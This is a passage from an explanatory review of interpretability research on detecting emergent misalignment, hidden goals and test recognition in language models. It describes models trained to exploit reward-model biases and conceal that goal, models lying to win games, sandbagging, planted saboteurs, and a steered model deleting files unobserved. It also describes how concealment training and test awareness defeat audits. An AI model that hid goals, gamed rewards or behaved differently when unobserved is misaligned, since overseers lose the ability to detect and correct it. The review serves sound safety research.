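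The reward-hacking result is more convincing as a warning than the 5 per cent result, because other evidence confirmed that the model behaved badly. The result also came from a kind of training the researchers had not used to choose the latent. But only the main test missed the faults, and ordinary tests of the model's outputs revealed them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows how much a single score can leave out. It tested eight open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, after fine-tuning on thirteen datasets. Deception rose especially consistently, while other changes varied widely between models. Broader tests of behaviour are therefore an obvious alternative to an internal monitor.

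### How early was the warning?

In the 5 per cent experiment, "early" refers to the share of bad data in the mixture. The experiment compared separate models, each fine-tuned on a different mixture, rather than following one model as it became misaligned. A developer whose data was 5 per cent bad might not have seen a failure later, because the feature and the misalignment score might both have stayed the same. The result is more directly useful for auditing data, since a rise in the feature could alert the developer to contamination that the misalignment test would miss.

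A score of zero also doesn't rule out a rare failure. If none of n independent answers shows the failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. This is the same rule that gave a limit of 3 in 1,000 for 1,000 clean responses.

Wang and colleagues do not state n, the number of answers, but it appears to have been about 1,100. They report rates of 28 and 8 per cent on individual questions, which would be 7 and 2 answers out of 25, and 25 answers to each of 44 questions make 1,100. They also describe a score of 0.1 per cent as a single answer, which fits one in 1,100. If so, the true rate could have been as high as about 0.27 per cent, or 2,700 in every million answers to such questions. A model with a true rate of 0.2 per cent would have scored zero about one time in nine.

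The feature may therefore have detected a fault that was already present but too rare for the test to catch, or a harmless change too small to affect any answer. Grading more answers would help to distinguish these possibilities. If none of 30,000 answers were misaligned, the upper limit on the rate of misaligned answers would fall to 0.01 per cent, but only for the 44 questions and only if the grader recognised every misaligned answer.

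Wang and colleagues also had to know about emergent misalignment before they could find the feature. They ranked latents using misaligned models, then chose among them by steering on questions known to bring out the misalignment. The nine models used for the ranking included ones trained on insecure code and on bad health advice, the two kinds of data in the 5 per cent experiment. The experiment therefore shows that a feature found in severe cases can detect mild versions of the same problem, but a team worried about an unknown failure would have no severe cases to start from.

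The researchers could demonstrate suppression only in visibly misaligned models, because a model that scores zero has no misalignment to reduce. The feature's role in the 5 per cent model is therefore unknown. One way to investigate would be to amplify the feature gradually in both the original model and the 5 per cent model. If the 5 per cent model began to misbehave at a lower steering strength, that would be some evidence that it was closer to misalignment.

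The feature may also have given less advance warning relative to a better test than the 44 questions. The score for security flaws in code was the first in a wider set of tests to rise above its baseline as the share of insecure code increased. A developer who tested the model on the topic of its fine-tuning might therefore have seen a warning in its outputs too, though perhaps not at 5 per cent.

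Wang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on human-written answers made some models incoherent and misaligned after only 5 to 10 steps, even when the data was harmless. Latent #10 was not very active in these models. The researchers think this was a different effect, in which the model produces garbled answers that sometimes happen to be malicious. Misalignment fell below 1 per cent once they excluded the less coherent versions. If they are right, latent #10's low activity avoided a false alarm, but a developer who relied on this latent to detect every kind of bad answer would have missed some.

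In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model misaligned by insecure code again, this time on correct health advice. Its misalignment score fell to 0.5 per cent, but the activation of latent #10 fell only part of the way to its original level. This model was more likely to write insecure code than one retrained on secure code. The remaining activation might therefore reflect a lasting fault, but a comparison between two retrained models is weak evidence for that.

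### Looking for a failure nobody has named

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their audit was relatively easy. They already knew what the bad behaviour was, had a set of questions that produced it, and had a grader that could easily recognise it. Their fine-tuning was also brief, so an SAE trained on the base model still worked on the fine-tuned ones. Longer training might change the model's representations enough to require other tools. Finally, they expected the misalignment to be among the largest internal changes because it was so prominent and the training data was so narrow.

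They did try to find the features without using the misalignment test. Instead of the 44 questions, they used 100 random examples from each of the nine fine-tuning datasets and ranked the latents by how much their activation had changed:

| Latent | Rank without the misalignment test |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm and satire (#31) | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction (#55) | 47 |
| Toxic persona (#10) | 58 |
| Sarcastic advice (#89) | 73 |

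An investigator who read the top 100 latents would have found all four, and would probably have noticed a label such as "toxic persona". Two of the ten latents from the main study fell outside the top 1,000. The ranking also came from models trained entirely on bad examples, so it doesn't show where the toxic persona would rank in a model trained on 5 per cent bad examples. Wang and colleagues did not try the steering stage without the test, and say they do not know how well it would work.

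The investigator would also have to sort through many irrelevant latents. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, examined the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each of several misaligned models. Most had no apparent connection with alignment and tracked things like particular tokens or conversation structure. Ranking latents by the size of the change makes the search manageable, but someone still has to recognise which changes are worrying, and that would be harder if the failure didn't involve an obviously villainous persona.

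### Does the signal rise first during training?

A direct test of early warning would follow a model through training and check whether the internal signal rises before the behaviour appears. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, did something close to this by tracking Gemma-2 2B as they fine-tuned it on insecure code. The model's activations became more similar to SAE features associated with insecure code and toxic language, and the similarity to the insecure-code features rose rapidly in the first steps. They report that the number of misaligned answers grew alongside these changes, but not how long a warning the features would have given.

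The clearest evidence on timing comes from a method that does not use an SAE. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used seven directions for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They found each direction by giving the original model opposing instructions and taking the difference between its average activations. Every 10 steps during fine-tuning, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its activations had moved along each direction. A regression model used these seven measurements to predict the percentage of misaligned answers, and the monitor raised an alarm if the prediction exceeded 6 per cent.

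The monitor was fitted on four datasets and tested on three others, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It missed 1.8 per cent of the checkpoints where the measured rate of misalignment was above 6 per cent (about 4 of 217) and wrongly flagged 2.0 per cent of the rest (about 5 of 251). It also did better than monitors based on SAE features. In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm at or before the checkpoint where misalignment crossed the threshold.

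This is encouraging, although an alarm at the same checkpoint gives no earlier warning than testing the model's behaviour there. The monitor would take less computation than a behavioural test, since it reads activations on a fixed set of prompts and doesn't require generating and grading answers. Nghiem and colleagues therefore suggest using it to decide when to run a full behavioural test. It must be trained on earlier runs in which the same model became misaligned, and may need recalibrating when the training method changes.

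One comparison shows the risk of relying on a single feature. Two Llama runs had moved about equally far along the main axis of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0 per cent of the time and the other 29.2 per cent. The full set of seven measurements distinguished the two runs.

Nadaf looked for a signal at the very first step of training. For a set of questions q unrelated to the training data, each paired with a misaligned answer a⁺ and an aligned answer a⁻, Nadaf measured Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's preference as

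M = average of [log p(a⁺ | q) − log p(a⁻ | q)]

M rises when the model comes to favour the misaligned answers. Nadaf used the gradients to calculate how much the first update would raise M for each of 75 groups of questions. The estimated rise was slightly larger for insecure code than for the same code presented as educational. Across the groups, the estimates correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual changes in M up to 375 steps later.

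The estimates mostly predicted which questions were easily moved by fine-tuning in general. M rose on average even when the code was educational. The answers the models wrote after training showed, if anything, the reverse of the ordering the first step suggested. Models trained on insecure code gave 1.8 to 5.2 per cent misaligned answers, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for those trained on the educational version. The first step therefore did not give a usable way to tell the dangerous dataset from the harmless one.

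A warning could also come before training begins. As described earlier, amplifying the toxic persona makes bad advice more likely, and Wang and colleagues used this effect to predict whether data was correct. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.82 for individual examples and 0.91 when they averaged over 6,000 examples. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) predicts specific failures by combining signals from the data and from the model before fine-tuning. One signal, the strength of the dataset's most corrupting influence, had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of kinds of failure that appeared after fine-tuning.

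Ordinary tests can sometimes give early enough warning too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested models every 5 steps during 40 steps of fine-tuning on insecure code. On average, the models had learned 93 per cent of the coding task before misalignment appeared, so a developer could stop at the last clean checkpoint and lose little of that learning. But a clean result has the same weakness as the zero in the 5 per cent experiment. It would be useful to know whether the toxic persona feature has already risen at those checkpoints, and whether models stopped there misbehave rarely or not at all.

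### Replications in open-weight models

GPT-4o is closed, so outsiders cannot repeat the original experiments on it. Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, had independently started similar work on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They found features that became more active in misaligned versions of both models, but stopped the project when they learned of OpenAI's work. They released their SAEs publicly.

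Vetter and colleagues ran a fuller replication in four models: the same Llama and Qwen models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned each on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and compared it with a version trained on good advice in the same field. The harmful versions gave misaligned answers to between 17 and 35 per cent of test questions, while the good versions did so for at most 0.5 per cent. Features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose, and those for refusal, safety and the model's identity as an assistant fell.

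The researchers then used the labels to select about 30 candidate features per model and steered with them. About 20 per cent of the candidates could produce misalignment while leaving no more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent. Steering with the strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent after fine-tuning. In three models, the researchers also steered with random features from the same lists. These produced misaligned answers 0.06 to 0.20 per cent of the time on average, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 per cent for the selected features.

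The replication supports the claim that features of this kind can control misalignment in several model families. Arditi and Chen had also found three of the four effective features in Llama and one in Qwen. The two teams chose features by different methods but used the same SAEs for these models, so the overlap does not show that other SAEs would contain the same features.

Vetter and colleagues also found no correlation between how much a feature rose during fine-tuning and how strongly it steered behaviour. A monitor that tracked the largest rise could therefore follow a feature with little influence. The features that caused the most misalignment were also not always the best at removing it. The top features in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to restore good behaviour across all three fields, although another Gemma 2 feature reduced misalignment to about 1 per cent.

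It is also unclear whether the warnings would apply to realistic data. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features and found stories about villains, domination and harmful uses of power. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. They note that a language model wrote every dataset known to cause the effect. The evidence that the toxic persona gives warning also comes from such data, so it is weak evidence about the mistakes that a developer's human-written data might contain.

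### Features that fall

A monitor that looks only for features becoming more active would miss any warning from features becoming less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, examined the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most when GPT-4o learned to give bad advice. Many of those that could restore good behaviour relate to answering questions or giving advice. The one that fell most, latent #-1, is especially active on the token that marks the start of the assistant's reply.

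Amplifying latent #-1 reduced misalignment to below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models, with less than 1 per cent of answers incoherent. But suppressing many of the latents that best restored good behaviour caused only limited misalignment in the original model. OpenAI concludes that the toxic persona drives misalignment, while the assistant features protect against it. If so, a fall in the assistant features might mean that a model is becoming more vulnerable, but the study did not test them at low doses of bad data.

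*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning may also weaken a model's ability to keep different characters distinct. This could happen alongside the shift towards a darker character that Wang and colleagues propose. The toxic persona feature should respond to that shift, but there is no particular reason to expect it to track a loss of distinctness, so a monitor that relies on the feature could miss that loss.

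### Using features to filter the data

Minegishi and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why toxic features rise at all. Because of superposition, the direction for insecure code overlaps slightly with the directions for toxic language. If fine-tuning moves the activations by αd_insecure, another feature with direction dⱼ changes by approximately

Δfⱼ ≈ α(dⱼ·d_insecure)

With a cosine of 0.2 between the insecure-code direction and the toxic feature's direction, a push of 10 along the first would raise the toxic feature by 2. So a small rise at 5 per cent bad data might be a side effect of learning some insecure code rather than a sign that the model was close to misbehaving.

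To test the idea, they found the 100 SAE features most associated with each kind of data and compared their directions. They then counted misaligned answers after fine-tuning:

| Model | Similarity of insecure-code and toxic features | Similarity of secure-code and toxic features | Misaligned answers after insecure code | Misaligned answers after secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.209 | 0.047 | 97 | 56 |
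| Gemma-2 9B | 0.173 | 0.044 | 63 | 16 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.139 | 0.051 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.303 | 0.045 | 35 | 11 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.168 | 0.076 | 81 | 11 |

In every model, the insecure-code features were closer to the toxic ones. Within the Gemma family, models with greater similarity were also more misaligned, but this trend covers only three models. It does not hold across families, because Llama had the highest similarity but gave fewer misaligned answers than three of the other models.

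The researchers then used the similarity to clean a mixture of secure and insecure code for Gemma-2 2B. Removing the half of the examples closest to the toxic features reduced misaligned answers from 87 to 57, a fall of 34.5 per cent. Removing a random half left 84. Having a language model choose which examples to remove left 59, so the features did not do meaningfully better than that simpler method. Both results are close to the 56 misaligned answers for secure code alone, which suggests that neither filter could have reduced misalignment much further. Minegishi and colleagues describe their analysis as mainly correlational, because they did not move the features closer together or further apart to see whether misalignment changed.

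### Blocking the features during training

Stronger evidence that these features matter comes from preventing them from rising in the first place. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, selected a small set of latents in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by much the same method as Wang and colleagues. They then fine-tuned the model with an extra penalty:

L_total = L_SFT + λL_block

L_SFT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a latent that rises with misalignment, L_block is the average over tokens of

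ReLU(z − z_base)²

where z is the latent's value in the model being trained and z_base is its value in a frozen copy of the original. If the frozen value is 3, a value of 5 adds a penalty of 4, while a value of 2 adds nothing. For latents that fall with misalignment, the two values change places.

The researchers chose the latents using bad financial advice and tested them in six fields. On average, blocking them reduced emergent misalignment by 93 per cent. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and the models became 4.14 per cent worse at the narrow task of giving bad advice in the chosen field. The models could therefore learn the bad advice without becoming broadly misaligned. Steering alone could not have shown this, because it tests what a feature can do in a finished model, not whether misalignment develops without the feature's rise.

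Nadaf got a similar result with a group of directions taken from Qwen before any fine-tuning. Removing them throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model produced up to 45.4 per cent misaligned answers. But removing them also kept the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so this intervention was less selective.

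When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for much longer, misalignment returned even with the latents blocked. Their evidence is consistent with it returning through other features or layers. If so, a monitor that tracked only the blocked latents would have missed it. A developer who both penalises a feature and uses it as an alarm therefore needs a separate way to check that the alarm still works.

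## Can features expose a goal or secret that a model was trained to hide?

Features can help expose a hidden goal, but the clearest successes come from models that researchers deliberately trained to have one. Simpler methods have often done as well or better. In the best-studied case, an investigator could find the goal by searching the training data.

Researchers plant secrets in models so that they can check whether an audit works. When auditors find nothing wrong with an ordinary model, either the model is sound or they missed the fault. To create a model organism, one team trains a known fault into a model. Another team then tries to find the fault without being told what it is, so researchers can tell whether the audit succeeded. Human auditors can test each model organism only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. Researchers can therefore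 repeat an audit many times with and without a particular tool.

### A goal hidden in a version of Claude

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to seek high scores from reward models. A reward model scores a language model's answers during reinforcement learning, in place of human raters. Its scores are sometimes wrong, and a language model can learn to exploit the errors.

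Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a model that was first trained on synthetic documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. The other five were held back as a test. If the model acted on these too, having only read about them, that would suggest it had the general goal of pleasing reward models and had not merely picked up 47 habits.

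*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three of them found it. Some of the secret could be learned without looking inside the model. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers made the model write the user's next message instead of an answer, 1.2 per cent of samples revealed something about the reward models' biases. When it had to continue a third-person description of the assistant, 11.4 per cent did. The same paper reports that the interpretability part of the original audit used an SAE whose training text included the synthetic documents.

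### What the training data gave away

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) repeated the audit with AI agents in place of people. A single agent found the goal in 13 per cent of attempts, and a system that combined the findings of many agents found it in 42 per cent. Anthropic had also used this audit to develop the agents, so these rates may overstate their ability. Interpretability tools and semantic search, which retrieves training data by its meaning, were key to the agents' success. But according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the model organism's own data and failed with one trained on text that left out the synthetic documents.

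The features may therefore have helped in a less impressive way. If the passages that most strongly activate a latent come from the documents about the Oxford study, the latent leads to a text that states the secret, and the SAE has worked as an elaborate search engine. Marks later wrote in an online discussion that semantic search had proved a good baseline in the original audit, and took this as a reason to expect interpretability of any kind to beat simpler methods on fewer tasks.

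Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tested whether tools trained only on generic text could reveal the goal. They gave an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 different combinations of tools and counted a win if the agent's report established that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases of reward models. Adding the SAE did not reliably raise the win rate for any combination of tools. The SAE had latents for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none that connected them.

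Their natural language autoencoder, which puts activations into words, did better. Agents with this tool could find the goal without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the descriptions of the model's activations referred to this as a known reward model bias. The part of the tool that writes the descriptions starts as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had already learned from the synthetic documents. This advantage is fair because a developer auditing its own model could also start from a copy of it. The choice of layer mattered, though. A version trained on activations from two thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

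But agents that could search only the pretraining text often searched for something like "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the descriptions gave them no further benefit. Agents with access to all the training data were less successful, because they expected the fault to come from the later stages of training and looked mainly there.

### A public copy, and 43 features of concealment

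Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model organism from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and released it. The copy also acted on the five preferences left out of its training. Before the last stage of training, it often confessed its goal when questioned. The researchers then trained it to prefer answers that hid the goal over answers that confessed it, and the confession rate fell to nearly zero, even when the questioner already knew the goal. The two tricks that had worked on the original model also stopped working.

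They next ran a standard SAE, trained on neither this model nor the synthetic documents, and examined the 20 latents most active on the token that introduces the assistant's reply. One of them, number 30277, fires where the model acts on a bias, for instance when it quotes a country's population in parentheses, recommends a film or urges the user to vote. It also fires on the synthetic documents, so it connects behaviours that have little in common except their origin. In the original Llama, however, it fires mostly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms, so it would raise many false alarms. The evidence shows when the latent fires, but not what happens when someone changes it. The researchers ran no audit with human teams and say they are unsure whether the latent would have led anyone to the goal.

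An independent researcher followed this up in 2026 by looking for features of concealment itself. The released data contains 3,573 pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that hides the goal and one that admits it. The researcher ran each response through the model, averaged the activations over its tokens, and compared all 65,536 latents between the two groups. Some latents would differ by chance, so the researcher used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. This lowered the threshold to about 0.00000076. The researcher reports that 43 latents passed, but one of the five listed as examples has a p-value of 0.0000045, which is above the threshold.

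A difference between averages can be statistically significant but too small to classify a single response. The most significant latent listed has a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻³⁰. With this many pairs, and if the strengths are roughly normally distributed, that latent would score the concealing response above the confessing one only about 58 per cent of the time. Several latents together might do better, but the follow-up reports neither a catch rate nor a false-alarm rate.

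The signal vanished when the researcher averaged over whole conversations instead of the final response. One likely reason is that both conversations in a pair share the earlier turns, which dilutes the difference between their final responses. Another possible reason is that the published code cuts each text off at 512 tokens, which would have removed many final responses entirely if the same limit applied to whole conversations.

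Running the same texts through the original Llama, which has no hidden goal, showed how much of the signal came from wording:

| Latent | Difference in the trained model | Difference in the original Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 33404 | 0.0168 | about 0 |
| 6725 | 0.0122 | 0.0015 |
| 53054 | 0.0398 | 0.0200 |
| 57634 | 0.0171 | 0.0283 |

Latent 57634, which passed only a looser threshold, separates the texts better in the original model, so it cannot depend on the hidden goal. Latent 53054 often fires on responses that praise the question and then avoid it, and half of its difference between the texts was present before the training. Latent 6725 fires on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model". Only latent 33404 looks like a product of the training, and it may just reflect familiarity with a kind of text, because the model was processing finished responses from its own training data, not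 generating responses that might hide the goal. The researcher did not steer with or ablate any of the latents, and says the results are correlations.

### Latents labelled "deception"

An auditor without paired confessions could instead start from the automatically written descriptions that come with public SAEs. Searching them for "deception" turns up many latents. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such latents respond when a model lies to win a game. The model takes over in the sixth round as the secret leader of one side, and the other players demand to know which side it is on. An honest answer would probably lose the game. All 38 models tested lied at least once, though some had only two trials.

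In a Gemma model, latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive during most of the lies. Only one, labelled "secrecy in interactions", fired reliably. Steering Llama 3.3 70B with any of more than 100 latents related to deception did not make it tell the truth about its side, even at the lowest setting. Similar steering with a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the method could work.

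There are several possible explanations. A latent that fires on stories about betrayal may track deception as a topic, which a model need not represent when it lies. The model may also treat the lie as a legitimate move in a game, a difficulty with role-play that Smith and colleagues raised. Or the deception may depend on many latents, so that suppressing one changes little. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They do not report how often the "secrecy" latent fires when a model answers honestly, and in a game built around secret roles it might fire then too.

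Their second experiment used 149 prompts that tempted Llama to trade on inside information. SAE latents clearly separated responses that made the trade from refusals, but the latents that differed most had labels such as "Trade execution code patterns" and "Securities market regulation". A response that makes a trade naturally contains the language of trading, so these latents may reflect only wording that anyone could read in the response.

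Researchers can also train a detector on many latents without using the latents' labels. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) did this for several kinds of lie told by Gemma-2-27B. Detectors trained on SAE latents generally scored the same as detectors trained on the raw activations, or slightly lower. The main exception was lies told under pressure to do harm, where the latents improved some scores.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

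One model organism cannot show whether a tool works in general. AuditBench contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on documents that describe it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

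The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end of each investigation it wrote ten guesses, and another model judged whether any matched the planted behaviour. The agent investigated each target 16 times with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
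| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, on many prompts at once | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, in many conversations at once | 53.2% |
| Completing replies from a given opening, on many prompts at once | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

In each of the three best tools, a second model writes up to 100 varied inputs and the agent reads the target's responses, without using the target's internals. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Tools that read or change activations raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group, the models trained on documents and with the milder concealment training. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by about 3.5 points.

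SAEs made a clear difference in one case. A model trained on documents had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific laws came up. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. If the SAE made no difference, a split at least this favourable to it among the nine successes would occur about once in 130 times. With 56 models, one such result could be luck, but here the agent asked about policy because it had seen latents for AI governance and criticism of government. Other tools did better still on the same model, including two that only sample text and succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

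The SAE might have done better with a different interface. The agent could see latents only for 50 fixed, general prompts, not for its own conversations. Some of the planted behaviours appear only in particular circumstances, and latents tied to those circumstances may never fire on a general prompt. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally.

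The agent also failed to use some of the evidence it had. For models that cheat at impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests, the SAE displayed latents for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for cheating. A more capable agent might have used these latents to find the cheating, so the result partly reflects Haiku 4.5's ability.

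### Hit rates without false-alarm rates

AuditBench measures hits much better than false alarms. Every target has a planted behaviour, so the agent is never tested on a model without one, and it is not penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. An agent that listed common faults such as flattery would sometimes succeed without any evidence. A developer auditing a real model would have to follow up all ten guesses, and all might be wrong.

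Some tools create false leads. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues found that models steered towards honesty often admit to faults they do not have, which the agent then spends time investigating. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports a similar problem with a method that does not use features. A model sandbags when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Extra training can reveal sandbagging by restoring the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score was not a reliable sign of deception.

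Even hit rates are uncertain when an audit covers only a few models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Anthropic trained three models to sabotage its work, for example by deleting data, and used them in a blind test of its own audits. Catching all three would still be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a hit rate as low as 37 per cent. Anthropic also had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and it tested its auditing methods as a whole, not features.

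### Are planted secrets too easy to find?

Many researchers suspect that a planted secret is easier to find than an accidental fault. As Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues acknowledge, fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. An accidental fault may be more diffuse. Planting a secret can also leave a written record. The search that found the goal hidden in Claude worked because training documents stated that goal in plain English, and nobody writes such documents for a goal that develops unnoticed.

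Training may also have taught the model to think of itself as having the fault. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns that a model that sandbagged for real might not represent its behaviour as deliberate underperformance, so a feature for deliberate underperformance might not activate. AuditBench gives some support to this concern. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3 per cent of runs with models that had learned from descriptions of their behaviour and had the milder concealment training, but on 22.2 per cent with models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger concealment training. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so the way researchers plant and hide a behaviour can greatly affect how hard it is to find, and nobody knows which version is closest to a natural fault.

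Planted secrets can be harder to find in other respects. Every AuditBench target has been trained not to confess its specific fault, unlike most models. A planted fault may also be too weak to detect. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, apparently the versions built on the smaller Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. The 95 per cent interval for the difference between its rate and ordinary Qwen's also had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points. Only seven passed. Failing to find a behaviour that a model barely shows is weak evidence against an auditor's tools.

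Tools for finding hidden faults can also be tested on behaviour that nobody planted. Anthropic's CHIVE project collects unexpected natural behaviours, edits the prompts and records how each edit changes the behaviour. An investigator can then try to predict those changes. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted them no better than agents that only read the transcript, so the weak results for such tools are not confined to planted faults. CHIVE needs behaviour that someone can observe, so it cannot test whether a tool would find a fully concealed goal. The usual defence of model organisms, that no other hidden faults can be scored, is nearly right for goals that leave no trace in a model's outputs.

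If planted secrets are easier to find than natural ones, a tool that exposes a planted goal may still miss a natural one. But a tool that misses clearly planted goals is unlikely to do better on subtler ones. The poor results of SAEs on AuditBench are therefore more informative than the one model on which they helped, at least for SAEs run on fixed prompts and read by a small agent.

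## What have features shown about frontier models before release and after incidents?

In publicly released models, features have mostly helped to interpret behaviour that people had already noticed in the outputs. Anthropic has published two partial exceptions. Suppressing features linked to recognising tests made Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehave in some tests it had otherwise passed, and unusually active features led investigators to discover rule-breaking during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. But when Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises, searches of the transcripts uncovered the incidents, and internal evidence gave only weak hints about why they happened.

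Nobody planted a fault in these models, so investigators have no known answer to check their findings against. Anthropic also studied its own models and chose which episodes to publish. Most of its findings appear in system cards, the reports developers release with new models to describe their testing.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the recognition of tests

Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote in its responses that a scenario looked like a test. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* examines whether the model also recognised tests without saying so, and how it would behave if it did not recognise them.

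They trained an SAE on the middle layer of a copy saved during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They then compared feature activity in an early copy and in the final model on several sets of prompts that test for misbehaviour. Four of the features that rose most had to do with fakery, fiction or AI safety:

- "fake or suspicious content", which is active on false statements and invented terms
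- "fictional content and entities"
- "machine-generated text", which is active on boilerplate and nonsense
- "rationalism and AI safety", which is active on discussions of AI safety and on websites where people hold them

The first of these rose more than any other feature on two of the four test sets, and ranked third and fifth on the other two. On ordinary chat questions, the features that rose the most were about formatting. On documents like those used in pretraining, features hardly changed.

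One test set consisted of honeypots, artificial scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. The researchers measured features only on the prompts in this set, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not have caused the rise. However, none of the four labels refers specifically to AI evaluations. The model may simply have become better at noticing artificial text. That could be enough to recognise these honeypots, which were very similar to scenarios from its training.

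Other features became less active. One responds to the outputs of mystical-sounding and often harmful AI characters, and another to jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model had really become better aligned, which fits OpenAI's finding that a toxic persona feature becomes more active with misalignment. Training therefore seems to have improved the model's behaviour and made it more alert to tests, so a good test score could reflect either change.

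### Suppressing the features

To separate the two, the researchers suppressed 14 directions and watched how the model's behaviour changed. Ten were SAE features: the four above and six others with labels such as "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts. For example, they subtracted the activations on "The following is a real scenario" from those on "The following is a fictional scenario".

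| Test set | Responses that mentioned a test, unedited | Misaligned actions, unedited | Misaligned actions with a direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, but suppressing only some of them led to misbehaviour. The highest misbehaviour rate may be somewhat exaggerated because it comes from the most effective of the 14. It was still below the roughly 11 per cent for the older Claude Sonnet 4, which also took misaligned actions in over 40 per cent of the research sabotage scenarios. Anthropic concludes that recognising tests explains part, but not all, of the new model's improvement.

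The researchers also suppressed ten randomly chosen SAE features at the same strength. This reduced mentions of tests by less and produced no misaligned actions. If each random feature ran on all 100 prompts, there were no misaligned actions in 1,000 responses, so a strong push in an arbitrary direction probably would not have had the same effect. But the random features matched only the other SAE features in length, not the four directions from paired prompts, so the control is less informative about those four.

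In one honeypot, emails show that the AI assistant has been sharing company techniques with students, and it can delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. The unedited model refused and did not mention a test. When researchers suppressed a direction for "testing", the model did its routine work and then deleted the files without discussing the decision. This suggests that the model originally refused partly because it recognized the test, even though its text showed no sign of this. Anthropic acknowledges that the edit may instead have weakened the model's reasoning.

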